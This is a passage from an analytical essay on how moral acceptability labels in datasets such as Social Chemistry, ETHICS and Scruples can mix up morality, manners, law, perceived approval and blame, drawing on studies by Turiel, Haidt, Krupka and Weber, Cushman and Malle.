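Quintelier and Fessler also turn the objection against the research that supports Turiel. For example, Huebner, Lee and Hauser (2010), in *The Moral-Conventional Distinction in Mature Moral Competence*, asked adults whether an act would still be wrong if the person lived somewhere where everyone else did it. The acts included yelling across a restaurant to get a waiter's attention and an angry student driving through a crowded part of campus, trying to hit people. There is probably no custom against yelling at waiters in a place where everyone does it, but even if everyone drives at crowds, people will still imagine that the victims object and that the authorities forbid it. Someone who answers "still wrong" about the driver might therefore be relying on conventions that the question left in place.

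This is a fair criticism of the method, but I doubt it changes the verdict on the driver. Few people would excuse him even if every rule and custom allowed what he did. The criticism matters more for milder harms such as spanking, where local rules do seem to guide many people's judgments.

The dispute is still open. Kumar (2015), in *Moral judgment as a natural kind*, argues that people think of moral wrongs as serious, general, independent of authority and objective. He allows exceptions, since these features only have to occur together most of the time. Kelly and colleagues think there are too many exceptions. Both sides would need to know more about a judgment than whether someone called the act wrong.

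### What one question leaves out

Haidt and colleagues began their interviews by asking people whether each act was "very wrong", "a little wrong" or "perfectly OK". These answers closely resemble acceptability labels. The researchers point out that such an answer doesn't show whether the person sees the act as wrong everywhere or only by local custom.

Their figures show how much this can matter. At most 35 per cent of the Philadelphia students' "wrong" labels expressed a universal judgment, compared with at least 67 per cent of those from the low-status adults in Recife. The students called the harmless acts wrong to some degree in 40 per cent of cases and judged them wrong everywhere in 14 per cent, so at most 14 in every 40 of their "wrong" labels were universal. For the Recife adults the figures were 91 and 70 per cent. Those two answers must overlap in at least 91 + 70 − 100 = 61 per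 cent of cases, so at least 61 in every 91 of their "wrong" labels were universal.

The researchers chose these stories to provoke, and the gap would surely be smaller for theft or assault. But a dataset that pooled the two groups would give different judgments the same label, and nobody could separate them afterwards.

General strictness also makes the labels harder to interpret. *Age-Related Differences in Contribution of Rule-Based Thinking toward Moral Evaluations* reports how acceptable people found violations of moral rules and of social conventions. The two ratings correlated at 0.72, so they share about half of their variation between people. A worker's high rate of "unacceptable" labels is therefore poor evidence of strong moral views. People may still tell the two kinds of rule apart, since the ratings would also correlate if some people were stricter than others about both.

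Social Chemistry asks workers whether a rule belongs to morality or to social norms. Forbes and colleagues give as an example of a moral rule that it is wrong to turn your back on friends who need help, and as an example of a social norm that it is good to shake hands with an opponent who has beaten you. But the answer usually shows how a second reader classifies the sentence, not whether the writer would apply the rule in another country or drop it if everybody agreed to.

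A researcher could check whether a label expresses a moral judgment by also asking the same annotator whether the act would still be wrong if everyone in the community accepted it and the rules allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in a country where people did it all the time. Asking both questions about every item would triple the work, but a random sample of a few hundred items would be enough to estimate how many of the labels express moral judgments.

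### Bad manners and disrespect

"Rude" can mean that somebody broke a local rule about how to behave, such as one about using cutlery. It can also mean that they treated another person as though that person didn't matter, which may be a moral wrong. These meanings are easy to confuse, and the same act often fits both because manners are partly a code for showing respect.

Turiel's questions help here too. If eating with one's hands became polite, nobody would have any reason left to object, but people who stammer would still feel humiliated by mimicry even if it became customary.

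The stories that Haidt and colleagues used include both kinds of rudeness. Eating with one's hands breaks a rule of manners but insults nobody. In another story, a woman cleans her bathroom with the flag, which is disrespectful, though she does it at home where nobody sees. Of all the adults, 21 per cent thought eating with one's hands was wrong everywhere, and 35 per cent thought the same of cleaning with the flag. In Philadelphia, the difference came from the low-status groups, since only 3 per cent of the students there thought either was wrong everywhere. So some people, but not all, treat disrespect as a moral matter even when there is no victim.

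A breach of table manners can also wrong the other people at the table. The philosopher Shaun Nichols asked people about a dinner guest who spits in his glass of water and then drinks it. Many objected even if the hosts had said anyone could spit in their food or drink, and Nichols attributed this to disgust. Royzman and two colleagues repeated the experiment in 2009 and asked whether the spitting affected anyone badly. Seventy-one per cent said it affected the other guests, and these people were more likely to condemn it despite the hosts' permission. The Stanford entry counts this as evidence that perceived harm matters more than disgust. An annotator who calls the spitting "rude" may well be thinking of its effect on the other guests.

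Two test items would help separate manners from morality. In the first, a cyclist sees a stranger step in front of a tram and shouts "Move!" without a please or an apology, which is impolite but saves the stranger's life. In the second, a man cheats a widow out of her savings over the phone while politely asking after her health and thanking her for her patience.

An annotator who judges only by manners would object to the warning but not the fraud, while one who judges by morality would object only to the fraud. The fraud is also disrespectful without being rude, because the man shows contempt for the widow while observing every courtesy. The wording of the warning matters because if the cyclist shouted "Move, you idiot!", an annotator might object to the insult but still think that shouting was right, and a single label couldn't record both judgments.

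In Social Chemistry, a rule such as "It's rude to shout at strangers" would give shouting the label "bad", so a norm critic that had learned many such rules could well penalise the cyclist. It might also pass the telephone call if the description emphasised the man's courtesy and mentioned the savings only briefly.

### A comparison with offensiveness labels

Labels for offensive language raise the same question about manners and morals. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries. Each person rated 40 social media comments in English on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", then filled in a questionnaire about moral values.

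Half the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which combined bad manners ("profanity, strongly impolite, rude or vulgar language") with the intention to insult a person or group. The others relied on their own understanding of the term. On a scale where 0 means not offensive at all, average regional ratings ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in a group of East Asian countries and Vietnam to 1.19 in the Arab countries. The definition reduced these regional differences somewhat but didn't remove them.

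Differences between individuals explained 39.5 per cent of the variation in offensiveness ratings, while differences between countries explained 2.9 per cent and differences between regions 0.7 per cent. One might expect country to matter more if offensiveness were mainly a breach of local manners. But people in the same country can have different manners, and everyone in the study read English well, which may have made the national groups more alike than their countries are.

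The questionnaire covered six moral concerns. Two of them, care (about hurting people) and purity (about physical and spiritual contamination), helped explain why regions differed. Davani and colleagues report no such effect for the other four, which include authority (about deference to leaders and tradition). This is some evidence that people who find a comment offensive are thinking about the person it hurts, not only about correct behaviour.

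The effects were small, though. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments only 0.14 points more offensive, and for purity the difference was 0.05 points. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after reading 40 comments, many of them nasty, which may have affected their answers.

A trained model can learn a similar mixture. Davani and colleagues compared their participants' ratings with scores from Perspective API, a commercial tool for detecting toxic comments. In the datasets they used, a toxic comment is one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion, so the definition covers both bad manners and disrespect. The tool's scores agreed slightly more with the ratings of participants who scored high on care.

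These ratings suggest that an annotator who calls something rude is often reporting both bad manners and hurt, in proportions that vary from person to person. The ratings are of comments, though, and people may judge acts differently.

### Illegal, wrong, or both

Some acts are legal but wrong. Slavery was legal in the American South, but 93 per cent of the people Kelly and colleagues asked did not think it was OK. A son who stops visiting his mother's grave breaks no law, yet 42 per cent of adults thought this was wrong everywhere.

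Other acts are illegal but harmless. Haidt and colleagues cite the philosopher Joel Feinberg's term "legal moralism" for laws that ban private acts because they are supposedly sinful, and give laws against gay sex between consenting adults as an example. More trivially, a driver who crosses an empty junction on a red light at 3am breaks the law but endangers nobody.

These cases show that wrongness and illegality differ, but not whether annotators distinguish between them. An annotator might think worse of an act simply because the law forbids it. The best evidence comes from six of the stories that Kelly and colleagues used, in which they changed only whether the authorities prohibited a harmful act. The table gives the percentage of people who said the act was OK.

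| Act | OK when prohibited | OK when not prohibited | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing soldiers in a mock interrogation | 9 | 58 | 49 |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 5 | 44 | 39 |
| Hitting | 14 | 52 | 38 |
| Whipping | 6 | 22 | 16 |
| Abusing prisoners | 1 | 15 | 14 |
| Pulling hair | 4 | 14 | 10 |

Prohibition made every act less acceptable. But if a dataset stored only the majority's answer, the label would change for only two of the six acts, the mock interrogation and the hitting. The majority rejected the other four whether or not anyone had prohibited them. A majority label can therefore look independent of the rules even when the rules changed the answers of more than a third of the annotators, as they did for spanking.

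It is harder to say how much of the effect is due to the law. In the spanking story, the law and the head teacher's instructions change together, and in the military story, the prohibition comes from the Pentagon and the sergeant's superiors. Someone who thinks teachers should follow instructions would object to the spanking whatever the law said.

People may also treat a prohibition as evidence about harm. Fraser suggested that they might trust the military to know whether rough training is necessary, and so infer from a ban that the trainees are suffering needlessly. The law would then affect their verdict by changing their beliefs about harm, and they would still be judging by morality. Alternatively, they may have taken "OK" to mean "allowed".

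In the study of whipping at sea, the ship's flag state allowed whipping in both versions, but people's verdicts still changed with the crew's custom. Some of what looks like respect for the law may therefore be respect for custom. Isolating the effect of the law would take the reverse design, with the custom and the orders fixed and only the law different. For instance, annotators could judge cycling in the park in two neighbouring towns with the same habits and accident records, where only one town bans it. If they thought cycling was worse in the town with the ban, illegality itself would be the likely reason.

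Annotators also need cases in which there is a good reason to break the rule, such as a driver speeding through an empty town to get a bleeding passenger to hospital. In the stories about the teacher and the sergeant, few people accepted the act once the authorities had banned it, but neither of them faced an emergency. An annotator who applies the law literally would call the driver's speeding unacceptable, whereas one who considers what speed limits are for would probably call it fine. The uniform story is a reason to ask about punishment separately, since people may want a rule enforced without thinking that breaking it is immoral.

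### Judgment, pressure and legality in Social Chemistry

Social Chemistry has separate questions about judgment, pressure and legality, so it should be possible to see how often the three differ. In Forbes and colleagues' plot of judgment against pressure, illegal actions cluster at the bad and strongly discouraged end, while some neutral actions carry strong pressure.

The cluster of illegal actions is weaker evidence about the law than it might seem. Many minor offences would go into the middle option for tolerated offences, which leaves "illegal" for the most obviously wrong acts, such as theft and murder. The rule-writers were also explaining the basics of behaviour, so they had little reason to mention the details of traffic law.

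The instructions also partly explain the neutral actions under strong pressure. "Wearing clothes" is an example of the middle point on the judgment scale, "Expected / OK", which the plots treat as zero, and "wearing clothes in public" is an example of the strongest pressure in favour of an action. A worker who followed both examples would record a morally neutral act under strong pressure. This is a real difference between pressure and praise, since nobody deserves credit for wearing clothes. But it doesn't show that people feel strongly about things they consider morally indifferent, because many would think it wrong to be naked in public.

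The plot has a further problem. Forbes and colleagues multiplied each judgment, from −2 to 2, by the share of people who supposedly agree with it, coded from 0 to 4:

score = judgment × agreement

An action that one rule calls "very bad" and about half of people would condemn scores −2 × 2 = −4. An action that is "bad" but universally condemned gets the same score, −1 × 4 = −4. An action that a rule calls "very bad" scores −2 × 0 = 0 if almost nobody agrees, and an action that everybody considers neutral also scores 0. Some of the points that look neutral in this plot could therefore represent strong opinions that few people share.

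A second plot avoids this by showing judgment and agreement separately, with colour for pressure. Pressure follows judgment closely when agreement is high, but less closely when agreement is low, where some neutral actions still carry strong pressure. Forbes and colleagues offer both plots only as illustrations and acknowledge that it is statistically improper to treat ranked categories as numbers, let alone multiply them.

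Their tests of trained models give a rough idea of the proportions. They asked each model to write an action with specified attributes, and people then checked whether the result had them. For comparison, they also checked actions from rules picked at random. The random actions matched the specified legality 74 per cent of the time. If random matches depend only on how common each option is, and one option has a share *s* with nearly all the rest in a second, then

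*s*² + (1 − *s*)² = 0.74

which gives *s* ≈ 0.85. So about 85 per cent of the actions probably fall under a single option, presumably "legal". By the same measure, random actions matched the specified judgment only 27 per cent of the time and the specified pressure 21 per cent, so the answers to those questions were much more evenly spread.

The largest model, a version of GPT-2, raised the match to 51 per cent for judgment and 42 per cent for pressure. For legality it stayed at 74 per cent, no better than picking at random. These models date from 2020, and current ones have far more legal knowledge. Still, the result is consistent with a dataset in which few actions are illegal and most of those are also plainly bad, since training on such data does little to teach a model the difference between illegal and bad.

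A random sample of nine rules about smoking includes rules based on different standards. The rule that it is bad to expose others to second-hand smoke concerns harm to other people, while the rule that smoking cigarettes is bad for your health is advice. The rule that you should not smoke inside could be a matter of manners, house rules or law, and the rule that you shouldn't smoke weed concerns something that is illegal in some places and not in others. A critic that learns only that smoking is "bad" cannot determine which of these objections applies when someone smokes alone in a field.

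Social Chemistry stores the answers separately, so researchers can search it for actions on which the answers conflict. One example from the instructions is coughing without covering one's mouth, which is legal but bad-mannered and possibly harmful to people nearby. Researchers could test whether a critic has learned more than the overlap between morality and the law by giving it legal actions that workers marked "very bad" and tolerated offences that they marked "OK".

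## What others approve of, and answering to look good

An annotator can have a clear opinion about an act and still report something else. Suppose the item reads "I called in sick because I was miserable after a break-up." An annotator may think this is fine, believe that most people would disapprove, and suspect that the researcher checking the answers is strict about honesty at work. They would answer "acceptable" if they were reporting their own view, but "unacceptable" if they were reporting what they think others approve of, or trying to look good or get paid.

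People's own moral views are distinct from their estimates of other people's views, but the two are usually very close. In *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs*, Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2024) asked workers on Mechanical Turk about everyday acts such as talking in a library or stealing a colleague's lunch. The workers rated how moral they personally thought each act was and how moral other people would think it. The two ratings correlated at 0.90.

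After ten trivia questions, the workers reread the stories with the added fact that either 20 or 80 per cent of the people in the story were doing the same thing. Across five studies, reading that a bad act was common raised workers' estimates of other people's moral views by 0.47 standard deviations. Their own views moved by 0.007, which is indistinguishable from no change. So the two ratings measure different things, even though they were almost identical before the researchers added this fact.

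Dataset builders could use the same method to find out what their own question measures. They could add to an item that four of the five people in the office do the same. If the labels become much milder, the workers are probably reporting what others think, and if the labels hardly change, the workers are probably reporting their own views.

### Paying people to match each other

Economists have a method for deliberately measuring perceived approval. In *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), Krupka and Weber asked 199 participants to rate each way a person could divide $10 with a stranger. The four options ran from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate", and the instructions explained "appropriate" as "consistent with moral or proper social behavior". At the end of each session, the experimenters picked one division at random and paid a bonus of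 $5 or $10 to everyone whose rating matched the most common one. A participant who wanted the bonus therefore had to set aside personal opinions and predict the others' answers, knowing that they were trying to do the same.

Krupka and Weber expected people to draw on shared norms to coordinate. To test this, they described the same divisions of $10 in two ways. In one version, the decider starts with all $10 and can give some away. In the other, both people start with $5 and the decider can give or take. The table shows some of the average ratings, on a scale from −1 (everyone answered "very inappropriate") to 1 (everyone answered "very appropriate").

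| Decider's and stranger's final shares | Decider starts with $10 | Rating | Both start with $5 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 and $0 | Gives nothing | −0.80 | Takes $5 | −0.90 |
| $8 and $2 | Gives $2 | −0.44 | Takes $3 | −0.67 |
| $6 and $4 | Gives $4 | 0.14 | Takes $1 | −0.09 |
| $5 and $5 | Gives $5 | 0.87 | Leaves things as they are | 0.93 |
| $0 and $10 | Gives everything | 0.18 | Gives everything | 0.04 |

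Participants expected others to judge taking more harshly than failing to give, even when both left each person with the same amount of money. These ratings helped predict how a separate group of students divided real money, which is good evidence that they capture a norm people act on. But they don't measure moral goodness. Giving all $10 to a stranger is more generous than giving half, yet its average rating was much lower. 43 per cent of participants rated it very appropriate and 26 per cent very inappropriate.

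The ratings this method produces also depend on which group people are trying to match. In *When in Rome*, Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022) had 155 students at an American business school rate tips on a $10 lunch, first to match others at the university, then to match participants born in the same country, and also according to their own opinion. The foreign-born students personally favoured a tip of 15.6 per cent on average, but guessed 16.6 per cent when matching the university. For those from countries where people normally tip less than in America, the tip they rated best was about three percentage points lower when matching their compatriots than when matching the university.

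American-born students' own opinions hardly differed from their guesses about opinions at the university. The two questions may therefore give the same answer for people in the majority and different answers for minorities and newcomers. The results for punctuality were weaker, and most of the differences could have been due to chance. The students also gave their own opinions last, after two rounds of guessing other people's, which may have made the answers more similar.

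In Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton's (2015) *Identifying social norms using coordination games: spectators vs. stakeholders*, givers, receivers and uninvolved third parties reported much the same norms about dividing money. This is some evidence against the worry that raters who picture themselves in the story will favour their own side.

### When crowdworkers need to agree to get paid

Some researchers ask crowd workers for their own opinions but reward agreement with other workers. They might pay a bonus for matching the majority, or drop workers who often disagree with the others. On Mechanical Turk, researchers can also refuse to pay for work they consider poor, and many tasks are open only to workers with a high rate of accepted work.

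It is easy to calculate what honesty costs under such a scheme. Suppose a worker privately finds an act acceptable but thinks there is a probability *p* that the majority will call it unacceptable, and matching the majority pays a bonus *b*. An honest answer earns *b*(1 − *p*) on average and a strategic one earns *bp*, so honesty costs

*bp* − *b*(1 − *p*) = *b*(2*p* − 1)

With a bonus of 10 cents and *p* = 0.7, the cost is 4 cents per item. This may matter to someone who labels hundreds of items a day, and the cost is higher if a mismatch also puts the base payment or access to later tasks at risk.

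Krupka and Weber's participants knew they were supposed to predict other people's ratings, so their answers can be read as predictions. When a crowd task asks for opinions but pays for agreement, some workers will give their own opinion and others will give the answer they expect to be paid for. The dataset records both in the same column. If a single reviewer decides who gets paid, workers in the second group have to guess that reviewer's opinion instead, and the labels may drift towards the research team's views. Checking answers against other workers or a reviewer makes more sense when the instructions give workers a rule to apply.

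Workers who are paid to agree can also coordinate on something other than a norm. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral option because participants might have chosen it simply as the obvious answer to coordinate on. The five-point scales in Social Chemistry and MM-SCALE both have a midpoint. If a researcher paid for agreement on such a scale, workers who were unsure about an act could earn well by always choosing the midpoint, and the labels would make many acts look more neutral than anyone thinks they are.

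### When people are wrong about what others think

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most people in a group privately hold one view but believe most of the others hold the opposite view. The landlords who underestimated one another's willingness to rent to an unmarried couple were close to this.

Suppose 70 of 100 workers privately think it is fine to call in sick after a break-up and 30 think it is wrong, but all 100 believe most people would condemn it. The share of "unacceptable" labels then depends on how many workers report their own view rather than what they think others believe.

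| Workers reporting what others think | "Unacceptable" labels | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | Acceptable |
| A quarter | 47.5% | Acceptable |
| Half | 65% | Unacceptable |
| All | 100% | Unacceptable |

The majority label changes once about 29 per cent of the workers give the answer they think other people would give. If the researcher pays workers for matching each other's answers, all 100 have a reason to answer "unacceptable". They all collect the bonus, which seems to confirm what they believed about everyone else. The labels are perfectly reliable and will pass any agreement filter, and a norm critic trained on them will score the act near 1, although seven in ten workers see nothing wrong with it.

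Although the labels misrepresent what people actually condemn, they accurately show what people expect others to condemn. A developer might use them to warn someone that colleagues could react badly.

Researchers can detect the problem by asking each worker two questions, "Do you think this is acceptable?" and "What percentage of the other workers will say it is?", and comparing the average guess with the percentage who actually said it was. Social Chemistry's question about anticipated agreement provides only the guesses.

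### Common behaviour seems more moral

What other people do may influence even workers who sincerely report their own views. In *Bidirectional associations between descriptive and injunctive norms*, Eriksson, Strimling and Coultas (2015) used an implicit association test, which times how quickly people sort words into paired categories, and found that people strongly associate "common" with "moral". Participants who were told what people usually do tended to infer what people ought to do, and vice versa. They often confused the two when recalling them later. Learning how common an act was also changed participants' own moral judgments, even when the information was about another country.

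Lindström, Jangard and colleagues (2018) tested the idea with a game in *The Role of a "Common Is Moral" Heuristic*. As Karolinska Institutet's *Behaviour is considered more moral the more common it is* (2017) describes, participants watched players who had each received money and could invest it for the whole group's benefit or keep it. After every round, the participants judged whether the choices were right and whether they deserved a fine. They rated generosity above selfishness throughout, but rated both as more moral and less deserving of a fine when most players behaved that way. The frequency of selfish behaviour also affected participants' willingness to spend their own money on punishing it.

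These results seem to conflict with the finding that learning an act was common left people's own moral views unchanged. The choice of groups to compare explains part of this. When Deutchman and colleagues compared workers who read that an act was common with workers who read that it was rare, the two groups' own moral ratings differed by 1.4 to 6.2 points out of 100, depending on the study. Their estimates of other people's moral views differed by 15 to 21 points.

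Workers' own views shifted more on conventions and questions of fairness, such as cheating on a test, than on harm. People also have settled opinions about familiar acts like these, but they have probably never thought about how much to invest in an experimenter's game. The effect on acceptability labels is therefore likely to be largest for unfamiliar acts and matters of custom, and small for theft or cruelty.

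*The common-is-moral association is stronger among less religious people* uses survey data from the European Values Study, in which more than 35,000 people in 31 countries rated how common and how justified eight acts were, including cheating on taxes and casual sex. People tended to find an act more justified if they thought it was common. A survey can't show which belief came first, though, and someone who cheats on taxes has a motive to think everyone does.

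It may also matter whose behaviour is common. In Goldring and Heiphetz's *Sensitivity to Ingroup and Outgroup Norms*, participants expected a character to see an act as especially moral if it was common in the character's own group, but not if it was common in another group. Participants were predicting someone else's judgment, so this doesn't contradict the finding that news from abroad can change a person's own.

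Asking workers for their own view therefore doesn't fully separate injunctive norms from descriptive ones in acceptability labels. Two workers with the same values might disagree about whether it's acceptable to run a blender at 5am because one of them lives on a street where everybody does it.

### GPT-4 and the typical American

In *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset*, Rodionov, Goertzel and Goertzel (2023) asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to judge samples of items from the benchmark. They report that its answers matched the labels much better when the prompt defined the context of the judgment, and they recommend stating whose perspective the model should take. For the commonsense scenarios, they asked what a "normal" or "typical" American would think. These results could suggest that ETHICS labels record perceived approval. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's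 answers that matched the labels.

| What the prompt asked | Short scenarios | Long scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Would a normal American find the act ethically acceptable? | 95 | not reported |
| Would a normal American call the author an "asshole"? | not reported | 60 |
| Would a typical American think the author did the right thing? | 78 | 78 |

GPT-4's good performance doesn't show that the workers had also been thinking about the typical American. All of these prompts mention an American, and the paper reports no result for the same scenarios without one, so we can't tell how much that phrase helped. The 17-point gap on the short scenarios must have another cause, such as the difference between "acceptable" and "the right thing", or chance. According to the paper, this part of the benchmark had only 50 examples.

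The clearest comparison comes from the justice part, where the model had to classify explanations as reasonable or unreasonable. Accuracy was 70 per cent with three random labelled examples in the prompt, 77 per cent with 50 random examples, and 86 per cent with the 50 examples most similar to the item. Rodionov and colleagues presented the examples as the answers of John, "a normal American person". They also had GPT-4 write a description of John's personality from his answers, but using it in the prompt did not work well. Examples of how workers had labelled similar items therefore helped the model, but they would have helped whatever the workers had in mind.

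Even a clean comparison that favoured the American prompt wouldn't show whether the workers reported their own views or guessed at their neighbours'. Naming the population specifies whose opinions to predict, which helps in either case. If every worker gave a personal opinion and most were ordinary Americans, the best prediction of their labels would still be what an ordinary American thinks. ETHICS may also have been in GPT-4's training data, as Rodionov and colleagues acknowledge.

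A better test would use items affected by pluralistic ignorance, such as acts that most Americans privately accept but think others condemn. One prompt could ask the model what Americans personally think of an act, and another could ask what Americans think other Americans believe about it. If the model can tell the two apart, comparing how well each prompt's answers match the labels would give some evidence of which question the workers answered, though it would be simpler to ask the workers.

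### Answering to look good

Social desirability bias depends on an audience, real or imagined. The most direct evidence on moral judgments comes from Rom and Conway's *The strategic moral self*, which reports seven studies using moral dilemmas. People correctly predicted how their answers would affect whether others saw them as warm or competent. They shifted their public answers, but not their private ones, towards whichever trait suited the situation.

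The bias can therefore make labels harsher or more lenient, depending on what the worker thinks the audience admires, so a researcher can't correct for it by making every label slightly milder.

Online anonymity should reduce social desirability bias, since the private answers didn't shift. Clausen and colleagues note that this bias can be stronger when an interviewer asks the questions in person or by telephone than when people answer anonymously online. They also mention the argument that Reddit's anonymity protects against it. Neither point shows how much bias remains in acceptability labels, and both kinds of annotator still have an audience even though their names are hidden. Other people can read and vote on Reddit users' verdicts, and the researcher who decides whether to pay crowdworkers can see their answers.

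People may be more likely to give answers that make them look good when they answer quickly. *Rushing to Appear Virtuous* reports an experiment in which 1,500 Americans were randomly assigned to complete a standard measure of social desirability bias either quickly or slowly. Those who answered quickly gave more socially desirable answers. Workers paid by the item have a reason to hurry, but the result may not carry over to acceptability labels, because the participants weren't judging acts.

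A technique called randomised response could give an estimate for labels. Suppose researchers suspect that workers are reluctant to admit finding some act acceptable. Each worker secretly flips a coin, answers "acceptable" on heads whatever they think, and answers honestly on tails. An "acceptable" answer no longer gives anyone away. If *π* is the share who really find the act acceptable, the expected share of "acceptable" answers is

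*A* = ½ + ½*π*, so *π* = 2*A* − 1

If 62 per cent answer "acceptable", the estimate for *π* is 24 per cent. If only 10 per cent of a similar group answer "acceptable" when asked directly, about 14 per cent of workers are probably hiding their opinion. The coin makes each label useless for training, so this method can check a sample of items but can't replace ordinary labelling.

### When the annotator asks a language model

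Workers can now also use chatbots to produce answers that look good. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier for machine-written text to estimate that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

This rate doesn't transfer directly to acceptability labels. Writing a summary takes minutes, while ticking "unacceptable" takes a second, so pasting the scenario into a chatbot may be more work than answering. Workers are more tempted to use a chatbot when they have to write rules of thumb or justify their ratings, which are also the tasks that reveal most about how people reason. Software agents that can operate a web page can now automate the ticking as well.

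Even a moderate amount of such use could mislead researchers. Suppose 60 per cent of people find an act unacceptable, 30 per cent of workers pass the question to a model that always answers "unacceptable", and the rest answer for themselves. The share of "unacceptable" labels rises to 0.7 × 60 + 30 = 72 per cent. The chance that at least four of five workers agree rises from about 42 to 59 per cent, so the labels look more reliable even though fewer people are judging the act. If developers then use these labels to test a similar model, its score will partly reflect its similarity to the model the workers used.

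Some researchers openly use models as annotators. Clausen and colleagues found datasets in which language models had labelled scenarios from games and film scripts. They object that using a model's output to evaluate models is circular, and that synthetic labels are poorly suited to research that aims to describe human judgment. Readers of those datasets at least know that a model produced the labels, but they can't tell when a crowd worker has used a chatbot without saying so.

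The labels in ETHICS, Social Chemistry 101 and Scruples predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so they are very unlikely to contain a chatbot's verdicts. Anyone who relabels the same scenarios today to check them would need to make sure the new annotators are not using chatbots to answer.

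## How "wrong", "acceptable", "forbidden" and "blameworthy" differ as labels

Even annotators who honestly give their own view and consider only morality have to answer in the words on the form. Some forms ask whether an act is "wrong", others whether it is "bad" or "acceptable". Psychologists who have tested whether the answers are interchangeable disagree about how far they are.

### Four kinds of moral judgment

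*Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021) sorts the judgments psychologists have studied into four classes. The classes differ in what the judgments are usually about and in which facts people need to make them.

| Class | Typical words | What it is about | Facts it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Bad, good | Anything | The behaviour and its outcome |
| Norm judgment | Permissible, acceptable, forbidden, should | An intentional action, usually before anyone has done it | The action |
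| Wrongness | Wrong, immoral | An intentional action that someone has done | The action and the person's mental states |
| Blame | Blameworthy | An intentional action, or unintentional behaviour and its outcome | Outcome, cause, intention, reasons, and whether the person could have prevented it |

Breaking your own leg is bad but not morally wrong, while breaking somebody else's is usually wrong only if you meant to. Malle drew 100 random uses of "morally wrong" from a billion-word collection of American English, and only one referred to behaviour that was arguably unintentional. Whether an act is wrong also depends on the person's reasons. A father who hurts his daughter does wrong, but not if he is pulling sea urchin spines out of her foot. Norm judgments, such as whether an act is forbidden, mostly don't depend on such reasons, so an act can be forbidden in general without being wrong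 in a particular case.

The words also differ in whether they come in degrees. In the same collection, phrases such as "pretty bad" or "how bad" are 216 times as common as uses of "bad" without a degree. For "permissible" and other norm words, the ratio is between 0.2 and 1.5. A yes-or-no label therefore suits "permissible" but loses information about "bad". Annotators using a five-point scale of acceptability have to grade something that people often treat as all or nothing.

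The distinction between norm judgments and wrongness judgments is the least certain part of this scheme. In one of Malle's studies, 65 per cent of participants said it was permissible to divert a runaway train so that it killed one person instead of several. If "wrong" meant "not permissible", about 35 per cent of a second, similar group should have called the diversion wrong, but 49 per cent did. However, the first group judged the option in advance and the second judged it after learning what the person decided, so the timing may explain the gap. Malle acknowledges that nobody has compared the two kinds of judgment systematically.

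### An accident and a failed attempt

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, tested several of these words on the same stories. In one, Jenny is in a sculpture class and has to weld metal with a partner. Cushman independently varied whether Jenny wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she believed the welding would burn it, and whether it did. In the accident version, Jenny neither wants nor expects to hurt her partner, but the hand gets burned. In the failed attempt version, she wants and expects to burn the hand, but her partner happens to let go of the metal.

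Separate groups of 160 people rated how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible or forbidden it was, how much blame Jenny deserved, or how much she should be punished. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each fact explained across eight settings like the sculpture class.

| Question | Belief | Desire | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
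| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

These percentages make the outcome look less important than it was, because each is proportional to the square of the difference that the fact made to the ratings. Taking square roots gives the relative size of the differences:

wrongness: √(3/62) ≈ 0.22  blame: √(22/50) ≈ 0.66

So a burned hand raised wrongness ratings about a fifth as much as Jenny's belief that she would burn it did, and blame ratings about two-thirds as much.

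Malle's classes and Cushman's results together suggest roughly the following verdicts.

| Word | Accident | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | Yes, if the word refers to the burn | Yes, if it refers to what Jenny tried to do |
| Forbidden | No, since students may weld in a welding class | Yes, if the action is "trying to burn someone", but not if it is "welding" |
| Wrong | Hardly | Yes |
| Blameworthy | Slightly, and more if Jenny should have known that metal carries heat | Yes, but less than if she had succeeded |

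According to Malle, people consistently judge a failed attempt more harshly than an accident, whether they are rating wrongness or blame. Changing the word widens or narrows the gap between the two ratings, so it changes a binary label only when it moves a rating across the annotator's threshold for "unacceptable". This is most likely for preventable accidents.

Annotators may also answer a different question when the one they are asked doesn't fit the case. It is unclear what it would mean for an accident to be impermissible, and Malle suspects that people who have to rate an accident on such a scale judge blame instead. Two annotators could agree on how much the narrator is to blame in "I knocked a stranger's laptop off the table" and still label it differently. One may call it wrong because the narrator should have been more careful, and the other may call it acceptable because it wasn't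 done on purpose.

Cushman's comparison is complicated by the fact that the question about wrongness concerned Jenny's behaviour, while the question about blame concerned Jenny herself. Malle replies that people normally use the words this way. The phrase "how wrong was what happened" never occurs in the billion-word collection. The size of the gap is also in doubt. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) compared judgments of people whose behaviour happened to turn out well or badly. Malle reports that luck had a similar, modest effect on wrongness and blame, and a smaller one on permissibility. A more recent review, *Mental states* (Kupfer and colleagues, 2026), still cites Cushman's experiments as evidence that people judging wrongness give priority to mental states.

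On Malle's account, the Scruples question "who is in the wrong?" is closer to a judgment of blame than of wrongness, so voters can hold somebody responsible for an accident. It also resembles "who is to blame?", which Malle treats separately because it is about which of several people caused the trouble.

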